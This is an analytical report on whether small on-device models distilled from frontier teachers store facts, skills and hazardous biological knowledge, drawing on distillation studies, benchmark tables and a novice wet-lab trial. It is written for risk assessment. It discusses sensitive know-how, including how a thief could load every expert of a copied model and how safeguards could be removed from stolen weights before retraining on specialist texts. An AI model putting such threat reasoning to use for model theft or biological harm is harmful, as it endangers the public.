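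Newer models of the same size do no better. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month at fixed size, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on reasoning, the gain was about 2 points a month. Training methods have evidently become better at fitting skills, but not facts, into a small model. That makes sense because a model that has learned how to add doesn't need to store every sum. The storage ratio therefore places no comparable limit on how much of a teacher's skill a phone model can hold.

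These results call for some caution. Li used models of increasing size to assign the questions to tiers, which builds in some of the larger models' advantage. But the four smallest of those models all came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI models show the same steep decline. The harder tiers are mostly questions about computer scientists, institutions and places, so they may be a poor guide to biology. Li also changed the scoring after a critique on the forum LessWrong, because the size estimates for closed models had depended heavily on how the test penalised wrong answers. The percentages in the table involve no such penalty.

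The test counts a refusal, such as "I don't know", as a miss, even if the model could have answered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 15%. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, down from 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Li attributes the drop mostly to refusals. Retraining can remove refusals from a copied model, so a cautious model's low score may understate how much knowledge a copy stores.

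For general facts, the table also gives a baseline for judging how much a phone model adds to existing exposure. DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight, so an attacker with the hardware to run it can already get far better recall of rare facts from it than any phone model of this size is likely to offer.

### Twenty billion weights in flash storage

Until recently, "phone-sized" meant about 3 billion parameters because the whole model had to fit into working memory. Even an ordinary mixture-of-experts model has to fit entirely in memory, because it can choose different experts for every token and flash storage is too slow to load new weights that often.

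Core Advanced avoids this by choosing its experts for a whole prompt. Apple says a small block of the model first processes the prompt and selects a set of experts. The device copies these from flash into working memory, where they join a large group of shared experts that the model uses for every prompt. Together they form a dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, which generates the answer. The model repeats the selection from time to time during generation. Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each kind of task, and used 1 billion in its speech and dictation tests.

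What a copy of such a model contains depends a good deal on whether its factual memory is that of a 20-billion-parameter model or a 4-billion-parameter one. Evidence from ordinary mixture-of-experts models favours the larger figure. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Their capacity per stored parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of dense models, or 1.5 times lower for facts that had appeared 100 times. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, while active parameters explained 41%. In the table, Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses about 4 billion parameters at a time, but its recall is close to that of the dense Gemma 3 27B and far above that of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models.

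Core Advanced might do somewhat worse than these comparisons suggest. A conventional model can use any expert at any token, but Core Advanced is limited for a while to the set it selected. If it selects the wrong experts for a question, it may fail to recall a fact that is stored in flash.

A thief who copied the model file would have every expert, and a workstation has enough memory to load them all at once. Someone who understood the format could ask the same question with different sets of experts loaded, or retrain the block that selects them. A copy therefore exposes whatever all 20 billion parameters contain, even though the phone never uses more than 4 billion at a time, which can store 1 GB of knowledge at 2 bits each.

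### A narrow subject needs little room

The storage argument is weakest for hazardous knowledge because that is only a small part of what a frontier model holds. The guess about Wikipedia and textbooks is that their 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or at most about 0.7 bits per word. At that rate, 100 specialist textbooks of 200,000 words each would contain about 14 million bits, or 1.7 MB. That is 0.2% of the 0.75 GB that a 3-billion-parameter model might hold, and 1.3% of the most pessimistic figure for 2-bit weights. A student could therefore lack almost everything that distinguishes its teacher and still have room for the written knowledge of an entire dangerous field.

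A model with room for a subject may still not have learned it. A small model trained on general web text would probably miss most specialist facts, for the same reason it misses the founding year of Eliot, Maine. But Li's results suggest that recall depends more on how often the training text states a fact than on how prominent its subject is. Models recalled the founding years of academic journals 20 percentage points more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns 31 points less often. Li's explanation is that citations repeat a journal's details, while a town's founding date tends to appear once, in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

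A developer can change those frequencies. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored random details about invented people because the training text repeated them 1,000 times in varied wording. Heavy training on scientific papers could likewise make a model store facts from a specialist field. So could training on a teacher's answers that repeatedly explain the same material, to the extent that distillation passes on facts at all.

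## Which skills and facts pass from teacher to student

A student may have enough capacity to store a fact and still never learn it from its teacher. Experiments that measure facts and skills separately mostly find that skills transfer more easily. The size of the difference depends on the training objective, how confident the teacher's predictions are, and what the student has already learned.

### Random tables as facts, branching sums as skill

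Most benchmark questions need both knowledge and reasoning, so a better score doesn't show which of them a student has gained. Tang and Yang separated the two with an artificial task. Each "fact" is a table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so a model has to memorise the entries. A query applies one table to two four-digit numbers, one digit position at a time, which takes four lookups.

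The skill is combining queries in the right order. In a chain such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, where ∘ stands for a query, each step after the first uses the result just before it. In a branching tree such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to finish one branch, then the other, and then go back for the first result. The chains and trees in the tests had seven steps.

Tang and Yang trained four open-weight models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 20 tables and on chains. The resulting models, used as the starting students, knew the 20 tables but could solve almost no trees. Tang and Yang then trained three copies of each student further to make teachers. One learned five more tables, one learned trees, and one learned both. They kept a fourth copy unchanged as the control. They then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the starting student, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The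 results table shows averages over the four models.

| Test | Student of the unchanged copy | Student of the trained teacher | Trained teacher's student, best of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees of unseen shapes, familiar tables | 0.72% | 79.10% | 88.11% |
| Single query to a withheld table | 0.03% | 13.12% | 15.74% |
| Chain of queries to withheld tables | – | 0.54% | 2.58% |

The students learned a general method for trees, since it worked on shapes that neither they nor their teachers had trained on. They learned far less of the tables. Lack of exposure doesn't explain this, because each withheld entry came up roughly 1,300 times during distillation, estimated from the number of training problems.

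The failure was probably less complete than the 13% figure makes it seem, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If errors fell evenly across the digits, 13% would mean that about 60% of lookups were right, compared with 10% for guessing. The paper prints one wrong answer, 0135 instead of 8135, that has three correct digits. The students had probably learned much of the tables, but too little to be reliable, and errors built up over a seven-step chain.

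### The objective matters more than the source of the text

Reverse KL hardly penalises a student for missing an answer that it considers very unlikely. To check that this was the cause, Tang and Yang varied the objective and the source of the training text independently in two of the models. These are the scores on single queries to withheld tables:

| Objective and text | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
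|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, student's text | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Forward KL, student's text | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Forward KL, teacher's text | 54.05% | 93.00% |

Forward KL restored much of the factual transfer, and the source of the text made almost no difference. The source mattered more for trees, where students that trained on their own text gave higher probability to correct workings under both objectives and were more accurate in three of four comparisons.

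A developer can also transfer both skills and facts. ToDi, a hybrid objective that balances forward and reverse KL separately for each possible token, brought Qwen3-4B to 64.3% on withheld tables and 86.4% on unseen trees. Two other hybrids left recall below 14%. The paper's title describes on-policy distillation as teaching skills "but not new knowledge", which is true of a common recipe but not of others that a developer could easily choose.

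Companies usually keep secret how they train their phone models. Subramanya said that Apple refined its models on Gemini's outputs, but did not say what training objective it used. The training sections of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describe both pretraining and later tuning as similar to Gemma 3's, and give neither a teacher nor a KL direction. Without those details, outsiders can't use these experiments to infer how many of a teacher's facts a company's phone model learned.

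Tang and Yang also tested real facts, though only with reverse KL. They collected 809 questions about things that became public in 2026, after the student's training data ended. The student answered 11.25% of them correctly before distillation and 9.64% afterwards, although its teacher answered 84.55%. In competition mathematics, the student's score rose from 17.41% to 23.88%, or 13 more problems out of 201. This closed about a quarter of the gap to its teacher, which scored 43.78%. A student of the knowledge teacher also solved 4 more problems than before, so some of the gain may have little to do with mathematical teaching.

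Every teacher in these experiments was the same size as its student and started from the same weights. This makes the comparison easy to interpret, because the teacher's only advantage was its extra training. But phone models learn from much larger models, and a 3-billion-parameter model doesn't have room for everything in a frontier model. The experiments don't test that difficulty, since the student certainly had room for five tables.

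### Facts that the teacher is unsure of

Forward KL helps only if the teacher's probabilities favour the right answer. Tang and Yang's teachers were perfectly accurate on the tables, but real teachers' predictions about obscure facts are often uncertain. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) studied distillation from such teachers in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, using students of 1 billion parameters and teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion.

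One study compared two stages of training with the same mixture of data. Some students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and then trained on another 60 billion in mid-training, a stage of further text prediction on selected, high-quality data. In the students that started from random weights, a moderate amount of forward KL, a loss that trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities (soft labels), improved both reasoning and recall compared with ordinary training. In mid-training, distillation improved reasoning, but no ordinary mix of soft labels and text matched the recall of a student trained without a teacher.

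These are the average scores with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. "Recall" means answering factual questions without multiple-choice options. The last two columns give the scores after every model went through the same post-training, the final tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Method in mid-training | Reasoning | Recall | Multiple-choice knowledge | Reasoning, after post-training | Recall, after post-training |
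|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 26.1 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 49.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

The loss in recall is small, and post-training nearly removes it. But a teacher that could raise reasoning by 10 points or more added nothing to recall.

The reason lies in how strongly training pushes the student towards the token that actually comes next. Suppose the student gives that token probability q and the teacher gives it p, and a share α of the loss comes from forward KL while the rest is ordinary training. The push on the token's logit is then

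push = (1 − q) − α(1 − p)

With no teacher, α is zero and the push is 1 − q. If the student doesn't know a fact at all, q is close to zero, so this push is close to 1. When α is one half, a teacher that gives the right token a probability of 0.95 lowers the push only to about 0.975, but a teacher that gives it 0.05 lowers the push to about 0.525. Even though the text states the fact plainly, the teacher's low probability roughly halves what the student learns from it.

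He and colleagues found that their teachers were much more certain about mathematics and instructions than about general web text. Students also learn easy facts early. When the facts were divided into five equal groups by the teacher's certainty, the student had learned 67% of the most certain group and 5% of the least certain group by the end of pretraining. The facts left for mid-training were therefore mostly ones the teacher was unsure of.

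The proposed remedy, Switch Distillation, uses soft labels only for the 20% of tokens on which the teacher is most certain, and ordinary training for the rest. It gave the best reasoning scores and kept most of the recall, because the student learned the rarer facts from the documents. An obscure fact found in a copy of such a student would therefore more likely have come from the developer's text collection than from the teacher.

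Distillation raised the multiple-choice scores by 6 to 8 points while recall fell, perhaps because a model that reasons better can eliminate wrong options. A distilled model's multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how many facts it learned from its teacher.

A frontier teacher might pass on more facts than these teachers did, since it recalls many rare facts that a 13-billion-parameter model can only guess at, and its soft labels for those facts would be more definite. No teacher in these studies was that large, so the results are better evidence about the mechanism than about how many facts a Gemini-sized teacher would pass on.

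The training text can also make a student lose facts, which looks like a failure of distillation. Swift and Psounis further trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on 100 million tokens of educational web pages. Its score on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, fell from 7.6% to 2.4% without a teacher, but only to 3.9% with soft labels from a teacher twice its size. So the new text displaced old facts, and the teacher reduced the loss. Their own method, which also trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal activations, kept the score at 7.6%, preserving the student's recall without adding to it. This method requires access to the teacher's weights.

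### When a stronger teacher helps and when it hurts

A developer might hope to solve these problems with the strongest available teacher, but stronger teachers can produce worse students. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to this effect. It predicts L_S, the student's loss on text it hasn't seen:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N^a + B / D^b)^g

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens used in distillation. L̃ is the loss the same student would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher. The other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments.

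The first term is the loss the student would have if it copied the teacher perfectly, and the rest is the student's shortfall. A larger student or more text shrinks the last bracket. A better teacher has a smaller L_T, which lowers the first term but increases the shortfall, because its predictions are harder to copy. While the teacher is weak, the first effect is larger, so the student improves too. Past a certain point, the shortfall grows faster than the teacher improves and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap.

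In this formula the teacher's size matters only through its loss, so a small, well-trained teacher and a large, poorly trained one with equal losses should produce equally good students. It predicted losses to within about 1%, but the researchers fitted it to soft-label training on one collection of English web text. Song and Zheng also point out that it predicts how well the student models text, not how closely the student resembles the teacher.

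Later experiments found the same limit with other measures. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 different teachers. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3% on average, the 3.8-billion one by 3.5%, and the 8-billion one by 2.8%. In the mid-training study, the 7-billion-parameter teacher generally produced better students than the 13-billion one. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that making the teacher stronger also stops helping beyond some point in on-policy distillation.

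Large teachers are expensive to run, and the limit gives phone makers another reason to use mid-sized ones for long training runs. It also makes a 3-billion-parameter student less likely to have learned a frontier model's full output probabilities in any detail.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who wants only one student and has to train a teacher for it would do better to spend all the compute on ordinary training. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists, or will also serve customers or train other students, but only below a compute threshold. Small students reach that threshold sooner, so a phone model trained on trillions of tokens may gain little from soft labels in pretraining, yet Apple and Google have both used them. One possible explanation is that their formula measures only text prediction. Lu and Liu found larger gains on benchmarks and unfamiliar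 kinds of text than on the kind of text used in training.

They also found that a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student, differing only in its random seed, still improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.5%. A teacher with less than half the parameters and less training improved it by 1.3%. Neither teacher could do much that the student wouldn't have learned to do alone, so some of the benefit of distillation must come from soft labels being easier to learn from. When a distilled phone model beats an ordinary one, part of the difference may therefore come from better training rather than from any special ability of the teacher.

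### From copying style to copying reasoning

Soft-label experiments don't cover the cheaper method of training on text the teacher has written. The best-known warning about that method, now dated, is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style, including its confidence, but they did no better than before on tests of factual knowledge and programming, and training on more conversations didn't help.

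The same paper reported an exception, in which a student trained on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of one benchmark quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark. The researchers concluded that imitating a narrow ability was feasible, but that closing the general gap would take either an enormous dataset or a better base model. Their broad dataset was about a thousandth the size of the base models' pretraining data.

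Since then, base models have become much better, and teachers now often write out their reasoning before they answer. A student trained on these reasoning traces sees the intermediate steps as well as the answer. In early 2025, DeepSeek's fine-tuned models showed how much this could improve a student's mathematics and programming. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example in which the student started with almost no ability. An 8-billion-parameter model asked to predict the main product of a chemical reaction got 1.2% right, and adding worked examples to the prompt left it at 1 to 2%. After training on 40,000 reasoning traces from Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, it got 31.0%.

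The student then trained on its own correct answers and reached 42.8% without further help from the teacher, which scored 57.4%. The owner of a copied student can train it the same way wherever answers are easy to check, so its score can rise after the copy is made.

The student's knowledge came only partly from the teacher. The researchers showed Kimi K3 the correct product and asked it to explain how the reaction produced it. For three classes of reaction, the prompts often left out the chemical that drives the change. Without the answer, Kimi K3 tended to conclude that nothing would happen. The student did much better on these classes because it had learned the answers from the dataset, along with Kimi K3's explanations. A stronger student with 27 billion parameters surpassed Kimi K3 overall after training on the same traces, which supports the 2023 conclusion that the base model matters.

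Style still passes very readily. Before distillation, the 8-billion-parameter model used phrases like "wait" to reconsider its reasoning in every trace. Only 11% of Kimi K3's traces contained such phrases, and after distillation only 13% of the student's did. The new skill was also fragile. Telling the student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points when it was tested after distillation and by 9.2 points when it was tested after the final stage of self-training.

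The benefit of reasoning traces depends on the task and on how complete the traces are. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained to operate websites completed 41.5% of test tasks when it learned from the teacher's reasoning and actions, and 33.6% when it learned from the actions alone. Cutting the reasoning off partway was worse than removing it, with a success rate of 31.0% in one case and 26.8% in another. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that small students can also struggle to use a stronger model's reasoning even when it is correct.

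### A student small enough for any phone

All these students except the smallest are at least as large as many on-device models. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, tested a student with 0.6 billion parameters that summarised news articles and labelled them by features such as tone and urgency. It was trained on teacher answers for 401 articles, without reasoning traces. A panel of three language models checked its summaries of 93 new articles.

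| Teacher | Student's summary quality | Student's labels | Student's faithfulness on short articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained base) | 56.3% | 47.9% | 64% |
| 8B reasoning model | 75.1% | 55.3% | 55% |
| 8B model without reasoning | 56.9% | 57.8% | 74% |
| 120B model, with added synthetic data | 71.0% | 66.3% | 36% |

The reasoning teacher scored 88.6% on summaries, and its student closed 58% of the gap while running about 50 times faster. The teacher without reasoning scored 68.8%, and its student was no better at summaries than the base model. The largest teacher's student was best at labels, although that comparison also includes the effect of the synthetic data. The students gained different strengths from different teachers, which a single overall score would have hidden.

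The problem from 2023 reappears in the short articles. The reasoning teacher wrote specific, concrete summaries, and its student learned that style without having the information to support it. When an article contained few specifics, the student invented details, in one case an "Obama-style conflict" that the source didn't mention. Only 22 articles were short, so the percentages are rough. A few examples in the prompt raised the base model's summary score to 70.2% without any training, so most of the apparent transfer was an ability the small model already had.

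### How far skill falls with size

A skill may take less storage than a long list of facts, but a small model still can't learn all of a large one's skills. Google DeepMind's published results for five sizes of Gemma 4 show how steeply performance declines as the models get smaller. The two smallest are the bases of Gemini Nano 4. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows simple formatting instructions. The last two rows come from the technical report.

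| Test | 31B | 26B, 3.8B active | 12B | E4B | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 85.2% | 82.6% | 77.2% | 69.4% | 60.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 84.3% | 82.3% | 78.8% | 58.6% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 89.2% | 88.3% | 77.5% | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.0% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| Codeforces rating | 2150 | 1718 | 1659 | 940 | 633 |
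| IFEval | 98.9% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| Terminal Bench Hard (tasks on a command line) | 36% | 14% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

The smallest model, E2B, follows instructions almost as well as the largest, the 31B model, but it solves fewer than half as many competition problems and a twelfth as many command-line tasks. Some of its percentages also overstate its ability. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. E2B scores only 18 points above that, while the 31B model scores 59 points above it.

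A student probably falls furthest behind its teacher on long tasks, because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 50-step task without an error about 60% of the time. At 97% per step, that drops to about 22%. A student that nearly matches its teacher on each step can therefore still be far behind on long tasks, which are the ones that make the teacher valuable.

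The table compares models of different sizes and doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. The published results don't indicate that the 31B model taught the smaller ones, and there is no version of E2B trained without a teacher to compare with. The decline would look much the same whether Google had distilled all of these models or none of them. The table does give a rough limit on how much skill a developer can currently fit into a phone-sized model by whatever methods Google used.

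The limit is also rising. E2B matches or beats Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model with about ten times as many effective parameters, on GPQA, AIME and both programming tests. Part of the improvement comes from E2B reasoning before it answers, which Gemma 3 didn't do. E2B still trails on MMLU Pro, which depends more on knowledge, by 60.0% to 67.6%.

The second column is the most relevant to Apple's Core Advanced. The 26B model uses only 3.8 billion parameters for each token, yet it nearly equals the 31B model in mathematics and science, so a model with few active parameters doesn't necessarily have weak skills. However, Core Advanced chooses its experts less often, and it did poorly on Simon's small mathematics test.

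Someone who wants general skill has little reason to copy any of these models from a phone, because the 31B model is free to download and its compressed weights, at 19.2 GB, fit on a single high-end graphics card. The narrow successes in chemistry and question answering suggest that a phone-sized student is most likely to beat the 31B model in a subject on which the student's developer trained it heavily.

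## Hazardous biological knowledge in small models

A phone maker has no obvious reason to train its assistant heavily on dangerous pathogens. Any hazardous biological knowledge in a phone-sized student model therefore probably comes from its general scientific training, and only testing can show how much the model has. Researchers have mostly tested open-weight models, so the evidence about phone models comes largely from other models of similar size.

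### Quiz scores by model size

Evaluations of hazardous biological knowledge usually start with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. It is a proxy because its developers removed the most sensitive material before publication, leaving questions that test closely related knowledge. A model that scores well probably has some hazardous knowledge too, but the test doesn't measure it directly.

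In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) ran the test on two families of open-weight models. They took each model's answer to be whichever of the four letters it gave the highest probability. A model trained to refuse still gives one letter the highest probability, so refusals can't hide its knowledge the way they could in Li's recall test.

The last column of the table allows for lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so

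k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

| Model | Parameters | WMDP-Bio score | Share known (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B | 51% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 57% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5B | 67% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7B | 75% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 73% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32B | 81% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70B | 82% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72B | 84% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 | 405B | 85% | 80% |

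The 3-billion-parameter Llama model has less than 1% of the largest one's parameters, but it has about two thirds as much knowledge by this measure. In Li's test, the same model recalled only 7% of the fourth-tier facts. Most WMDP questions must therefore be about things that many texts mention, or have wrong options that a model can rule out.

According to Meta's model card, the company trained the two smallest Llama models partly on soft labels from its 8B and 70B models. The scores don't show how much these teachers contributed, and Alibaba's 1.5B Qwen model did as well as the 3B Llama model.

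Newer small models score somewhat higher. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports 73.5% for Qwen-2.5 7B, 78.6% for Qwen-3 8B and 79.4% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A general model the size of Apple's Core Advanced could therefore plausibly reach about 80%, and one the size of AFM 3 Core perhaps 65 to 70%. These guesses are based on size alone, and could be too high for a model that Apple has compressed to a few bits per weight or one whose developer removed hazardous documents before training.

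Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is more reassuring. It rates the open-weight models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "low", based on internal multiple-choice questions. Google gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemma 3 knows less than other models or was asked harder questions.

### What a quiz misses

RAND, an American research institute, gave the WMDP-Bio benchmark to two human experts, who had up to a week and no outside resources. They averaged 60.5%. Qwen's 1.5B model scores higher, although either expert would be a better choice to run an experiment.

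Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, explain why such results are a poor measure of danger. They find that WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, possibly because its developers built it to test unlearning (further training meant to remove knowledge) rather than to measure laboratory skill. They also consider the test saturated, meaning that the best models all score too close to the top for it to distinguish them. They argue that a poor score on a biology benchmark is good evidence of low risk, while a good score is ambiguous.

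The models on phones are small enough that their WMDP-Bio scores still differ meaningfully, but the benchmark makes them look closer to frontier models than they are. Shanghai AI Lab also used BioLP-Bench, which has 800 laboratory protocols, each with a planted mistake that would ruin the experiment. The model has to find the mistake and describe it in its own words, so it can't answer by eliminating options.

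| | WMDP-Bio | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 73.5% | 8.9% |
| Qwen-3 8B, with reasoning | 78.6% | 12.2% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87.7% | 45.1% |
| Human experts | 60.5% | 38.4% |

On the quiz, the three small models come within 16 points of o4-mini, a strong commercial model of mid-2025. On the protocols, o4-mini finds four to twenty times as many mistakes as they do. Llama-3.1 70B finds only 3.6% of the mistakes, so size doesn't fully explain the gap, and reasoning seems to matter a good deal.

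### The Virology Capabilities Test

Ho and Berg put more weight on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with virologists. Its questions describe practical problems in virology experiments, and test-takers have to work out what is going wrong or what to do next. The virologists tried to write questions whose answers aren't on the internet, and they left out explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

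That low figure owes something to the marking. In the usual format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. If it judges each of n statements correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the question right is

score = aⁿ

On a question with six statements, a model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time scores 26%, and one that does so 90% of the time scores 53%. Moderate differences in knowledge therefore produce large differences in score. Random guessing earns at most about 6%.

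There are few published Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) results for models that would fit on a phone. The closest available result is for CWM, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). CWM scored 23.8% on the questions that need no images, about the same as the experts' 22%. A phone model with 3 billion parameters would probably do worse. A recent general-purpose model with 20 billion might do better, since Meta built CWM for code.

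The same report illustrates that quiz scores poorly distinguish between models near the top. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 86.4% and 86.3% on WMDP-Bio, but 27.3% and 40.7% on the VCT. The VCT scores have margins of error of 7 or 8 points either way because the test had only 101 questions, but the gap is still much larger than the one on WMDP-Bio.

Much larger open-weight models now score far higher than the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on a newer version of the VCT, again without the image questions, which make up about three fifths of the test. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, while experts scored 21.1%. On a companion test about human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%. SecureBio's reference score for experts on that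 test is 31%, which CWM had only matched.

Open-weight models are the baseline for measuring how much exposure a phone model adds. The best of them need server hardware, but OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single data-centre graphics card. An attacker who can rent such a card has no reason to extract a phone model that does worse on the same questions.

All of these results come from models as their developers released them. Someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further on specialist texts, and even a small model has room for that material. Meta didn't test such retraining because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in building language models. The scores are therefore closer to a lower limit on what a determined attacker could get. But the same attacker could retrain an open-weight model instead, so this adds nothing to the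 student's marginal exposure.

Neither benchmark tests whether a person can do the work. Ho and Berg describe two objections from sceptics, that much laboratory skill comes only from practice and that making a virus takes equipment and materials that are costly and hard to acquire unnoticed. They think both objections have some force but may be overstated, because virologists don't rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. They conclude that answering the first objection would probably take trials with people in real laboratories.

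### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the web and the frontier models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025. The other 76 could use the web but no AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges.

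Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

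Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the web-only group (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and the gap was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 steps.

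Records of participants' activity suggest why the models didn't help more. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and novices didn't know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, presumably because a video can demonstrate a technique that text can only describe. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the web-only group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

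The result contrasts sharply with those from tests taken at a computer. In a study by Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, with SecureBio and two universities, novices answered difficult biology questions. Those with AI models consistently beat those with only internet search, and on several benchmarks they beat trained experts. AI evidently helps novices much more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

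### The argument from weak frontier help

Hong and colleagues didn't test phone models, but their trial supports an argument about them:

1. Frontier models of mid-2025 gave novices little help in completing laboratory work.
2. A phone-sized student is less capable in biology than those models.
3. A less capable model doesn't help novices more than a more capable one.
4. A copied student would therefore give novices little help.

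The third premise is the easiest to accept. Wrong answers were one of the main problems in the trial, and a weaker model gives more of them. A student model could be an exception if it answered questions the frontier models refused, but the frontier models in the trial already had one layer of safeguards removed.

The second premise was safe in 2025 but is less so now. The trial's participants could use o4-mini, which scores 77.8% on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, according to Shanghai AI Lab. Google reports 82.3% for Gemma 4 26B, which is not much larger than Core Advanced. The two tests may have differed in their details, but Gemma 4 26B apparently at least matches o4-mini at scientific reasoning. E4B, the base of Gemini Nano 4 Full, is still well behind at 58.6%. The premise is more secure for rare facts, because models of a given size haven't become noticeably better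 at recalling them.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise and about how far the conclusion extends beyond novices with a chatbot.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the web-only group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but only nine people did in total. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

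After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. Both intervals include that ratio, so the trial can't rule out a relative benefit as large as predicted.

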